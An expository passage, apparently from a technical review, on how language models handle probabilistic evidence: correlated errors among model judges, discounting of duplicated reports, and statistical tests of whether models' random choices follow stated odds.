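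Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, ran a similar check on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither of which was new by then, in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials. In one experiment, the model read about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Both models came close to the answers that their own estimates implied, as people do.

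This is weak evidence that the models can use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, their answer was that no nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the base rate makes no difference. The models were still not always consistent. Claude always gave 100% when it estimated the share of nurses first, but its typical answer was 95% when that question came last.

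Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to rate a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had performed surgery. Earlier in the same session, the models had made their own estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, the typical ratings were 3 or 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning.

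That charge is not entirely fair. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman in the second question must both be doctors, so the person is wrong to call the man more likely to be one. A low rating for accuracy is therefore consistent with the models' own figures. The lowest possible rating for fairness is harder to justify, because the person had at worst made a mistake about probability.

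### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can use the base rate correctly and still get the wrong probability by counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a request is as likely to be harmful as not, and three checks all flag it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the checks are independent, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% probability that the request is harmful. If the second and third checks only repeat the first, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

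Two checks are independent in the sense used here if, among harmful requests, the result of one does not change the chances of the other's, and the same holds among harmless requests. Good checks can still agree often because they are right, and this does no harm. Checks that make the same mistakes on the same requests are not independent. In the earlier example, a flag from a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the probability from 8.7% to 90%. If the second detector were the first one under a new name, its flag would leave the probability at 8.7%.

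Most real cases lie in between. Shao and colleagues calculated exact answers for three reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being correct. The table shows how much evidence the reports provide when all three agree, depending on how closely their errors are correlated. The last column applies these figures to a claim that starts with a 50% probability of being true.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Resulting probability |
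| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of what the second and third reports would have added.

### Repeated answers and panels of similar models

People often ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Separate calls are independent draws from the model's distribution, but they are not independent evidence about the world, because they only reveal which answers the model tends to give. Repetition therefore reduces the effect of chance in the draws but doesn't correct the model's own mistakes. If the model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time, the majority of many calls will almost certainly be right, but if it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

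Asking several different models should help more, but they also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

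Some of this agreement would occur even among models with nothing in common, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the reason for the overlap hardly matters when counting votes. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks as correct the mistakes it would also have made.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and then calculated the panel's effective size:

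effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But a separate test, in which the judges picked the better of two responses, gave a similar figure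 of 2.0 effective votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss among ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. It also reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding a retrained copy of the same model therefore provides less new evidence than adding a different model, but the errors of different models are still far from independent.

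The formula for effective votes is an approximation. For three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 1.88 effective votes, while the exact value in the example by Shao and colleagues is 1.70. If we apply their exact method to three checks that each have a likelihood ratio of 4, with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, three flags raise even odds to about 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88%. A single flag would raise them to 4 to 1, and three independent flags would raise them to 64 to 1.

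### Whether models notice shared evidence

A model that reads several reports, or several other models' answers, should give them less combined weight when their errors are correlated. Shao and colleagues tested whether models do this when the prompt states which reports share a source and how strongly their errors are correlated. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made almost exactly the right correction at every level of correlation. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, counted three agreeing reports as about 2.9 independent ones even when the second and third were certain to match the first. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave such reports even more weight.

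A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the correlation between the errors was 0.6 or 1, but made its answers worse when the correlation was 0 or 0.3. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and so discarded good evidence. When the errors were independent, their answers went from almost perfect to typically about 21 percentage points off. GPT-6 Luna, which gives evidence too little weight, improved slightly in the same case, although it seldom gave the answer the instruction called for. Developers should therefore compare a model's answers with and without the instruction before adopting it.

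These prompts gave the models all the information they needed about the dependence. Ordinary text seldom does, and much of it repeats other text. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that models are easily swayed by repetition, because training reinforces whatever appears often, regardless of its source. The paper proposes this as a theory and does not test it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested the effect of repeating news reports in a prompt. They made up 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports, and measured how often each model accepted the claims as true.

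| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and the note about the shared source did not significantly change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more cautious about identical copies than about differently worded reports, and the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. It also rejected nearly all the claims when the prompt had no note but included a table that traced every report to the same wire story. This is the experiment's best evidence that a model can recognise dependence without being told to look for it.

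Three copies of a report should be worth as much as one, and the note brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers close to those for a single report when Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as well as true or false. The model chose "unsure" for 89% of claims with one report and for all of them with three copies and the note. Without the note, it accepted 59% of the claims with three copies. Its earlier 0% looks like an overcorrection next to the 64% of claims it accepted with one report, but in that test it had to answer true or false. It did less well when the shared story was harder to see, accepting 36% of claims with three reworded versions of one story even though a note said that they were rewrites.

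Neither Shao and colleagues nor Metales and colleagues tested whether a model discounts the votes of other language models for their shared mistakes. That would be harder than spotting a copied news story, because the votes could come from different companies' models and give different reasons. Nine matching verdicts don't show whether they provide as much evidence as nine independent votes or only two. To discount them correctly, a model would need separate information about how often such models make the same mistakes.

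## How to test whether a model's choices are random

To test whether a model's choices are random, a tester collects many of them and compares them with what independent draws from the target distribution would look like. The choices may have the wrong frequencies or depend on one another, and a test for one of these faults can miss the other.

### Collecting the choices

Separate calls show the probability a model gives each option for a particular prompt. They barely test whether the model can keep a series of choices independent, because separate calls are independent anyway unless something changes during the experiment. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) reports a small drift over a long series of runs, probably due to hardware or numerical precision, and recommends shuffling the order of prompts and temperatures.

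Batch generation, in which the model lists many values in one response, is cheaper than a separate call for each value, but the model can see what it has already written. If the list contains too many heads, the model can add tails, so the list may have the right proportions even if the model can't make a single choice randomly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, requested 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions by both methods. GPT-4o passed a frequency test on six of the distributions with batches and on none with separate calls.

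A single batch also can't show whether the model would write the same list again, so the tester needs to compare many batches. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten lists of 20 coin flips, the flips came in the same order in each list. Gu and colleagues tallied the first value of each batch across repeated runs and found that these values did not follow the target distribution.

Showing a model its earlier choices in each new call tests how it reacts to its own history, which matters for a long conversation or a repeated game. This method is slow because the calls must run one after another. The result also depends on how much history the prompt includes. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier choices, it chose digits fairly evenly, but when they showed it only the last choice, it mostly switched between 7 and either 1 or 2.

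If a provider reveals next-token probabilities and the model answers without writing any reasoning first, a tester can read the probability of a one-token answer directly instead of tallying repeated answers.

### Testing the frequencies

For categories, such as heads and tails or the digits 0 to 9, the usual test is chi-square. It compares the number of times each option appeared, O, with the number expected under the target distribution, E:

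χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose a model gives 60 heads in 100 flips. A fair coin should give about 50 heads and 50 tails, so χ² is 10²/50 + 10²/50, or 4.0. The p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin would be at least this far off, is about 0.046. The model therefore fails at the common threshold of 0.05 but passes at the lower threshold of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used. The chi-square p-value is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 0.057. Because 60 heads is a borderline result, it makes sense to collect more flips.

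For continuous values, such as decimals between 0 and 1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max |F̂(x) − F(x)|.

F̂(x) is the share of the model's values that are no greater than x, and F(x) is the expected share. If 70% of a model's supposedly uniform values fall below 0.5, the gap between the two at 0.5 is 0.2. With 1,000 independent values, a gap of more than about 0.05 is significant at the 1% level. Zhao and colleagues compared each model with 1,000 simulated values instead of the exact F(x), which raises the required gap to about 0.07 and makes the test a little easier to pass.

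A p-value doesn't show how large an error is. If a model gives 52 heads in 100 flips, χ² is 0.16 and the p-value is 0.69. If it gives 5,200 heads in 10,000 flips, χ² is 16 and the p-value is about 0.00006, although the share of heads is the same. Testers should therefore also report a distance. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute differences between the observed shares p and the target shares q:

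TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It is 0.02 in both of these cases and 0.10 for 60 heads in 100.

Total variation distance ignores how far apart the options are. If the target is an even spread over the numbers from 1 to 10, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 10 both score 0.9. Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability would have to move, on average, to match the target:

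W = ∫ |F̂(x) − F(x)| dx.

By this measure, always answering 5 gives an error of 2.5 and always answering 10 gives an error of 4.5. The distance is in the same units as the numbers, so it is hard to compare across distributions. Zhao and colleagues found that it rose from about 0.1 for simple distributions to about 1.5 for complex ones, but part of that rise could reflect the wider spread of the complex ones. They also included the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the true distance between it and any finite sample is infinite.

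Normalised entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread over K options:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K.

Normalized entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives every option equally often. It is not very sensitive near the top of the scale, since a 60/40 split still scores 0.97. It also suits only targets where every option should be equally likely. A model that follows a 70/30 target perfectly scores 0.88, and so does one that reverses the two proportions.

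### Testing independence

If a model answers HTHTHT… for 100 flips, it gives 50 heads and 50 tails. A chi-square test for equal frequencies gives a statistic of 0, a perfect fit, even though each flip after the first is predictable from the one before it.

The simplest check is to count the switches between heads and tails. Twenty flips contain 19 neighbouring pairs, and each pair from a fair coin differs with probability 1/2, so the average number of switches is 9.5, with a standard deviation of √19/2, or about 2.2. A single list with 13 switches is unremarkable. But if 50 lists from separate calls average 13, the excess is more than 11 standard errors and chance can't plausibly explain it. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the expected share of switches is 2p(1 − p), so a correct 70/30 sequence should switch only 42% of the time on average.

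A fixed pattern such as HHTTHHTT… can have the right number of switches, but you can detect it by checking the run lengths. A run is an unbroken series of the same result. Every run in this pattern has length 2, whereas about half of a fair coin's runs have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and so on. The longest run in 100 fair flips averages about seven.

Autocorrelation measures whether values a fixed number of places apart tend to be similar or different. At a distance, or lag, of k places it is

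rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²,

where heads count as 1 and tails as 0, and x̄ is the average. For n independent values, about 95% of these correlations fall within ±1.96/√n. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the same limits to the model's uncertainty over successive tokens. If a tester checks 30 different lags, one or two will probably fall outside the limits by chance.

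| 100 flips | Chi-square | Switches | Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Autocorrelation at lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual range for a fair coin | 0 to 3.8 | 40 to 59 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| HTHTHTHT… | 0 | 99 | −0.99 | 0.98 |
| HHTTHHTT… | 0 | 49 | 0.01 | −0.98 |

Autocorrelation isn't meaningful for options such as colours, which have no numerical order. For these, a tester can make a table of transition counts, which records how often each option follows itself and each of the others. Gu and colleagues did this for the digits that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose when it could see all its earlier choices. Independent draws would have repeated the previous digit about 102 times in 1,023 transitions, but the model repeated it only 14 times.

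The totals in the same table are also suspicious because they are too even. Their chi-square is about 1.7, while a random source choosing among ten digits would average 9. Random draws would be this even only about four times in 1,000. A frequency test that checks only for large deviations would miss this, and the model would pass easily.

Singh found a similar contrast in batches of whole numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The batches passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the numbers were evenly distributed, but failed every independence test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more likely to miss an uneven distribution when the data are whole numbers, so passing it was weak evidence that the frequencies were right.

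### The NIST test suite

NIST's collection of tests for random number generators combines many of these checks. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) lists 15 tests, all for sequences of bits. Some count 1s or runs. The spectral test looks for repeating patterns, and the approximate entropy test measures how well the last few bits predict the next. The linear complexity test finds the shortest linear feedback shift register, a simple circuit, that could produce the whole sequence.

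Choices that are not already bits need careful conversion before a test that takes bits as input. If someone writes the digits 0 to 9 as four bits each, the leading bit is 1 only for 8 and 9, so even perfectly random digits will fail the test.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Randomness and Entropy*, asked several models, most of them from 2024, for 10,000 whole numbers up to 255. They ran nine tests on the numbers, mostly from the NIST suite. Gemini 1.5 passed 31% of its tests, Phi-3 passed 22% in one run and 25% in another, Gemma 2 27B passed 11%, and Llama 3.1 8B passed none. Python's random number generators passed 88% to 91%.

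Python's generators fell short of 100% because the software counts a test as passed only if its p-value is between 0.1 and 0.99. A perfect generator's p-values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it would pass about 89% of the time. The gap between Python and the models is far too large to result from this scoring rule, but the ranking of the models is much less certain, because a score like Gemma's 11% is one test out of nine.

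Karanjai and colleagues report setting the temperature to 0, at which the software always takes the most likely token. Their experiment therefore shows whether the models' most likely text looks random, not how well the models make random choices when tokens are sampled.

Some NIST tests give no valid result for very lopsided sequences. The runs test, for example, requires roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Leaving out the missing results may make the worst sequences look better than they are, and filling them in can be worse. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) used test results to identify which model, with which settings, had written a sequence. They first replaced missing values with the average for the same model and settings, so the filled-in values revealed the answer. Removing this leak cut the original method's accuracy with eight sequences from 96% to 25%.

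### Swapping the order and the labels

The tester should vary the order of the options, but analyse each order separately before combining the results. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If half the prompts say "heads or tails" and half say "tails or heads", the combined results will be exactly 50% heads. The model will look fair, even though anyone who has read the prompt can predict its answer.

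Using only one order doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model choosing among five directions favoured "up". When the researchers listed the same directions in another order, the model favoured "left" and "right".

Tests also need to vary the labels. Richardeau and colleagues asked 25 open models, in 237 versions with different settings, for random sequences of two symbols. The sequences passed 74% of NIST randomness tests on average when the symbols were 0 and 1, but only 46% with other pairs. Testing only 0 and 1 would have overestimated how randomly the models choose between two arbitrary options.

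The language of the prompt can also affect a model's choices. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.1 chose heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. With 50 flips in each language, a fair coin could plausibly produce the Chinese result but not the English one.

### How many draws are enough

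For a fair coin, the share of heads will usually be within about 10 percentage points of 50% after 100 flips, 3 points after 1,000 and 1 point after 10,000. Choices with more options need more draws. A common rule for the chi-square test is to expect each option to appear at least five times, which means at least 500 draws for the numbers from 1 to 100.

Distances can also mislead in small samples, because even a perfect generator's draws almost never match the target distribution exactly. With 200 uniform draws from 1 to 100, the average total variation distance is about 0.27. A tester can find the baseline by simulating the same number of draws from a perfect generator and calculating the same score.

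Entropy has a particularly low ceiling when there are many options and few draws. Zheng and colleagues asked models for a random four-digit PIN 50 times and reported a normalised entropy of 0.99 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. There are 10,000 possible PINs, but 50 draws can include at most 50 of them, so the highest possible score under their printed formula is

ln 50 / ln 10,000 ≈ 0.42.

The reported score must have been calculated in some other way. Even dividing by ln 50 would not show that the model was choosing from all 10,000 PINs, because 50 draws from a favoured set of 1,000 would also contain few repeats. Several repeats would still be clear evidence that the model chooses some PINs too often, since 50 fair draws contain an average of only 0.12 matching pairs.

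When each draw comes from a separate call, a constant bias produces lower p-values in larger samples, because more data make any real error easier to detect. The fall alone is therefore not evidence that a model is getting worse, though Zhao and colleagues treated it as such. A growing distance from the target distribution within longer batches is better evidence of decline, because a model's later choices in a batch can depend on its earlier ones.

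### Recording the settings

The same model can pass or fail a randomness test depending on its sampling settings. At temperature 0, separate calls should always return the same answer, whatever odds the model gives the options. Gu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at temperature 0.6, which turns a choice that would be exactly 70/30 at temperature 1 into about 80/20 if each option is a single token. They also kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so if each letter of the alphabet is one token, at least six letters cannot be chosen.

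Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can also change the result. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 gave 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a number from 1 to 100.

Testers should also record whether the model could run code or use other tools, since its numbers may then come from an ordinary pseudo-random generator. Those numbers still need checking. When Karanjai and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 access to such a tool and collected 100,000 numbers, nearly all the values appeared about equally often, but the number 1 appeared 730 times instead of about 390.

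## What models return when asked for one random choice

When asked to choose at random among options that are supposed to be equally likely, language models tend to return some more often than others. According to Zhao and colleagues, Aspen Hopkins, Alex Renda and Michael Carbin reported this for random whole numbers in 2023. Newer models do the same. The pattern is clearest when each choice is requested in a separate call.

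### Favourite numbers and letters

Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o each of several simple requests 200 times, in separate calls. The model tended to answer 42, but it showed an even stronger preference for at least one other answer.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Fair share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
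| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls, so excluding one overused number led it to overuse another. Models from five other families also overused particular numbers between 1 and 100, namely 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, GPT-4o gave answers that clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for evenly spread decimals.

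Gu and colleagues found the same problem in larger and newer models. They asked two Gemini models and two Qwen3 models for random digits, decimals between 0 and 1, and draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), with 1,024 separate calls for each. Every model failed every test. The best result came from Gemini 3.0 Pro on the normal distribution, where a perfect generator would do as badly only about twice in 10⁴² attempts. When Qwen3-14B drew from a normal distribution, it favoured values about half a standard deviation to either side of the mean, though values near the mean should be the most common, perhaps because a draw so close to the mean doesn't look random enough.

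### Draws from named distributions

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. Their 15 distributions ranged from a coin that gives 1 with probability 70% to heavy-tailed distributions little known outside statistics. To test separate calls, they wrote a prompt that named the distribution and its parameters and asked for exactly one number, then sent it 1,000 times.

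Ten of the eleven models failed on all 15 distributions. The other, Llama 4 Scout, passed only on the 70% coin. The models did somewhat better when asked for samples in batches, with the median model passing on one distribution (7%) and the best, GPT-4o, passing on six (40%).

The errors were large. A model that always answered 0 would be at a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 from the standard normal distribution. In separate calls, GPT-5.2 was at 0.57, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout were at 0.82 and 0.83, slightly worse than always answering 0. On the coin with a 70% chance of 1, five models had the same distance, 0.32. Always answering 1 would give a distance of about 0.30, so these five probably never returned a 0.

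Batches look better than separate calls because the model can correct imbalances as it writes. For decimals between 0 and 1, GPT-4o's distance from the target was 0.02 in a batch and 0.16 in separate calls.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, observed this correction in a list of only two answers. They asked for two independent answers, each to be 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. At a probability of 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always returned 0 first and 1 second. Half the answers were therefore 1s, almost exactly the right share, but anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted both.

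Longer lists were also too regular. When Yang and Zhang asked five models for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being 1, most models usually wrote exactly one 1. Independent draws would produce exactly one 1 in only 35% of lists. Qwen 3 wrote no 1s in 98.8% of lists, compared with an expected 20%.

### Following stated odds

A request for an even choice gives a model no reason to prefer any answer, so perhaps unsurprisingly, its choice follows a habit. Unequal odds are a harder test because the prompt specifies how often each option should be chosen.

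Yang and Zhang asked eight models for a single 1 or 0, telling them the probability of a 1, and repeated the request in 100 separate calls at each probability. The models almost never returned 1 when its probability was below 50%, and almost always did when it was above 50%. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 1 only twice in 100 calls. A graph of how often the models returned 1 against the stated probability therefore looks like a step, whereas following the odds would produce a diagonal line.

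When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so the odds affected only which option it always chose. Another prompt gave each end of a five-point scale a 50% chance and the three middle points no chance. GPT-4o avoided the middle points, as instructed, but chose the same end every time.

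The results were less consistent with three options. In one of Yang and Zhang's tests, the stated probabilities were 50% for 0, 40% for 1 and 10% for 2. The share of 0s ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, so some models never returned the most likely option.

More realistic tasks did not help. Yang and Zhang described a fragment of genetic code that matched two genes equally well, and asked which gene to assign it to. Of the fragments already assigned with certainty, 1,000 belonged to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. A model should therefore choose A 40% of the time to keep the totals representative. All five models tested calculated the 40% correctly in every run but almost never chose A.

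Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator, with seven coat colours equally likely. Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green. The heights in the descriptions should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but no model got above 5.6 cm.

### Results from late 2026

*Do Language Models Mix?*, from November 2026, includes a careful version of the stated-odds task. The prompt told the model to choose between two letters, such as J and F, picking one with a stated probability and the other with the remaining probability. The nine stated probabilities ranged from 1/100 to 99/100. Each was tested with 12 versions of the prompt, which used three pairs of letters and varied which letter had the stated probability and which came first. The three commercial models made 120 choices at each probability and the three open models made 480.

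The table shows how often each model chose the less likely letter when it could reason in writing first but had no random number generator and no record of earlier choices. It leaves out the 50/50 prompts, where neither letter is less likely.

| Model | Less likely letter chosen | Expected if the model followed the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 960 | 166 |
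| GPT-6 Luna | 6 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 46 of 3,840 | 666 |

Some of the nine probabilities are more informative than others. At 1/100, a perfectly random chooser would miss the unlikely letter in all 120 attempts about 30% of the time, so a count of zero is only weak evidence that a model isn't choosing randomly. At 1/4, the chance of 120 misses is about one in a thousand trillion. Haiku and Gemini Flash never chose the 1/4 option, and Luna chose it in 1.7% of its replies.

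People tend to make the opposite mistake in a related task. When they repeatedly guess which of two events will come next, and one happens 70% of the time, many guess that event about 70% of the time. This is called probability matching, and the economist Nir Vulkan wrote about it in 2000. Matching is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always guessing the common event is right 70% of the time.

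*Do Language Models Mix?* contrasts this human tendency with Gemma 4, which always chose the likelier letter. But the two tasks have different right answers. In a guessing game, always choosing the likelier event is the best policy, and people who match do worse. The experiment's prompt told the models to match, but they followed the policy that is best in a guessing game.

### Whether written reasoning helps

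The open models answered both with and without written reasoning, so comparing their answers shows the effect of reasoning. The usual measure of error was the average gap across the nine probabilities between a letter's stated probability and the share of times the model chose it. A model that always chose the likelier letter, but split its choices evenly at 50/50, would have an average error of 15.4 percentage points.

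| Model | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.1 points | 18.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.2 points | 17.6 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 29.8 points | 18.7 points |

Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's error, but its immediate answers didn't match the stated odds either. In those answers, it chose a letter with a stated probability of 1/100 in 18% of replies and one with a stated probability of 1/4 in 21%, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Its choices varied, which happened to bring its average closer to the targets.

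Nemotron improved because its immediate answers had a different fault. It favoured whichever letter the instruction named first as the one to choose, and picked that letter 56% of the time even when the letter's stated probability was 1/100. With reasoning, that share fell to 0.2%. Its choices then depended on the stated probabilities, but it nearly always chose the likelier letter.

In a keyword search of the reasoning, 88% of Nemotron's replies and 68% of Qwen3.8's included a statement that the model could not produce a random outcome. Many replies also described the result of an imaginary coin toss or die roll, including 82% of Nemotron's and about 65% of Gemma 4's. The model chooses that result, so it can be just as biased as the final answer. The search only detects phrases and can't show that they determined the choice.

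### Order, wording and labels

When the odds are exactly 50/50, small features of the prompt have a large effect. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the letter named in the instruction in 35% of replies when that letter came first in the list of options and in 67% when it came second. The two biases cancelled out, so its overall rate was an almost perfect 51%. Gemma 4 chose the named letter 45% of the time when it came first and 95% when it came second.

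A model's choice can depend on which words it is offered and in what order. Yang and Zhang gave models pairs such as "sun" and "moon", with a 50% probability for each word, and tested both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred "moon". With "cat" and "dog", Gemini mostly chose whichever word came first. Lowering the first word's probability to 49% overrode these preferences in Gemini, which then chose the second word every time for all 11 pairs, including "sun" and "moon".

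Zheng and colleagues looked for such preferences on a larger scale with RandomBench, a set of 200 choices, half of them with images. They gave each choice to each of seven models 50 times, with written reasoning switched off. In English, average normalised entropy on the text questions ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. On the image questions, it ranged from 0.07 for Claude to 0.68 for Grok 4 Fast. Choosing uniformly at random would give an average of about 0.98 with 50 draws from four options.

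These averages probably overstate the problem, because some questions favor one answer. One question shows a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" on it and asks the model to name the animal. Six of the seven models always answered "dog", which may be a mistake but is not a failure to choose randomly. Another question includes an option marked "Recommended".

Models favoured different answers when the same request was made in different languages. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads in 32% of coin flips in English and 74% in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split its flips evenly in Spanish but gave the same side all 50 times in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose tails at least 90% of the time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but chose heads at least 90% of the time in French. When asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 gave a fair variety of numbers in English but the same number every time in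 Chinese.

When Zheng and colleagues offered four empty options labelled A to D, most models still preferred C. Changing the labels did not remove the bias. With Greek letters as labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ in 86% of replies to one question and Grok 4 Fast chose it in 72%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that γ is popular because scientific texts use it often, but a preference for the third option would explain the result equally well, since γ is the third Greek letter and C is the third Latin one. When the labels were random strings of characters, Claude chose one of them 84% of the time.

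Models also favor particular letters when they write exam questions. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, in separate calls, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 55% of its correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 47% at B and 5.5% at D. A student who always chose the most common letter on either model's exam would score about twice as high as one who guessed at random.

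Zheng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving the same PIN when asked for a random four-digit one. Most other models have nearly perfect PIN scores, but those scores have the same fault as the impossible 0.99 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, so they are not evidence that the models choose PINs well. The fault seems to affect only the PIN scores, because the printed formula reproduces the scores on questions with few options.

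### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature may do very little to stop a model from repeating itself if it reasons before it answers. Yang and Zhang set Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the highest its interface allows, and the model's graph was still a step function.

Immediate answers become more varied at higher temperatures, but not in the right proportions. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 points. The error rose slightly to 9.5 points at 1.25, and about 15% of the replies were unusable at 1.5. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any temperature from 0.25 to 1.5.

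Zhao and colleagues repeated their separate-call tests with GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Of the 120 combinations of model, distribution and temperature, only GPT-4o on the Cauchy distribution at 1.2 passed. When asked for batches of samples at 1.2, GPT-4o produced garbled output for three of the distributions, with no readable list in five attempts at each.

Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at higher temperatures, up to 10. The answers came closer to the target as the temperature rose, but still failed every test. At the highest temperatures, the models often failed to give a number in the required format, and more of the numbers they gave were absurdly large.

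Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's two highest logits differed by more than 14 for some targets. They calculated that turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 choice would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows a maximum of 2. Even without that limit, such a high temperature would make every irrelevant token more likely, so the model would often write neither option.

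## What models produce when asked for a random sequence

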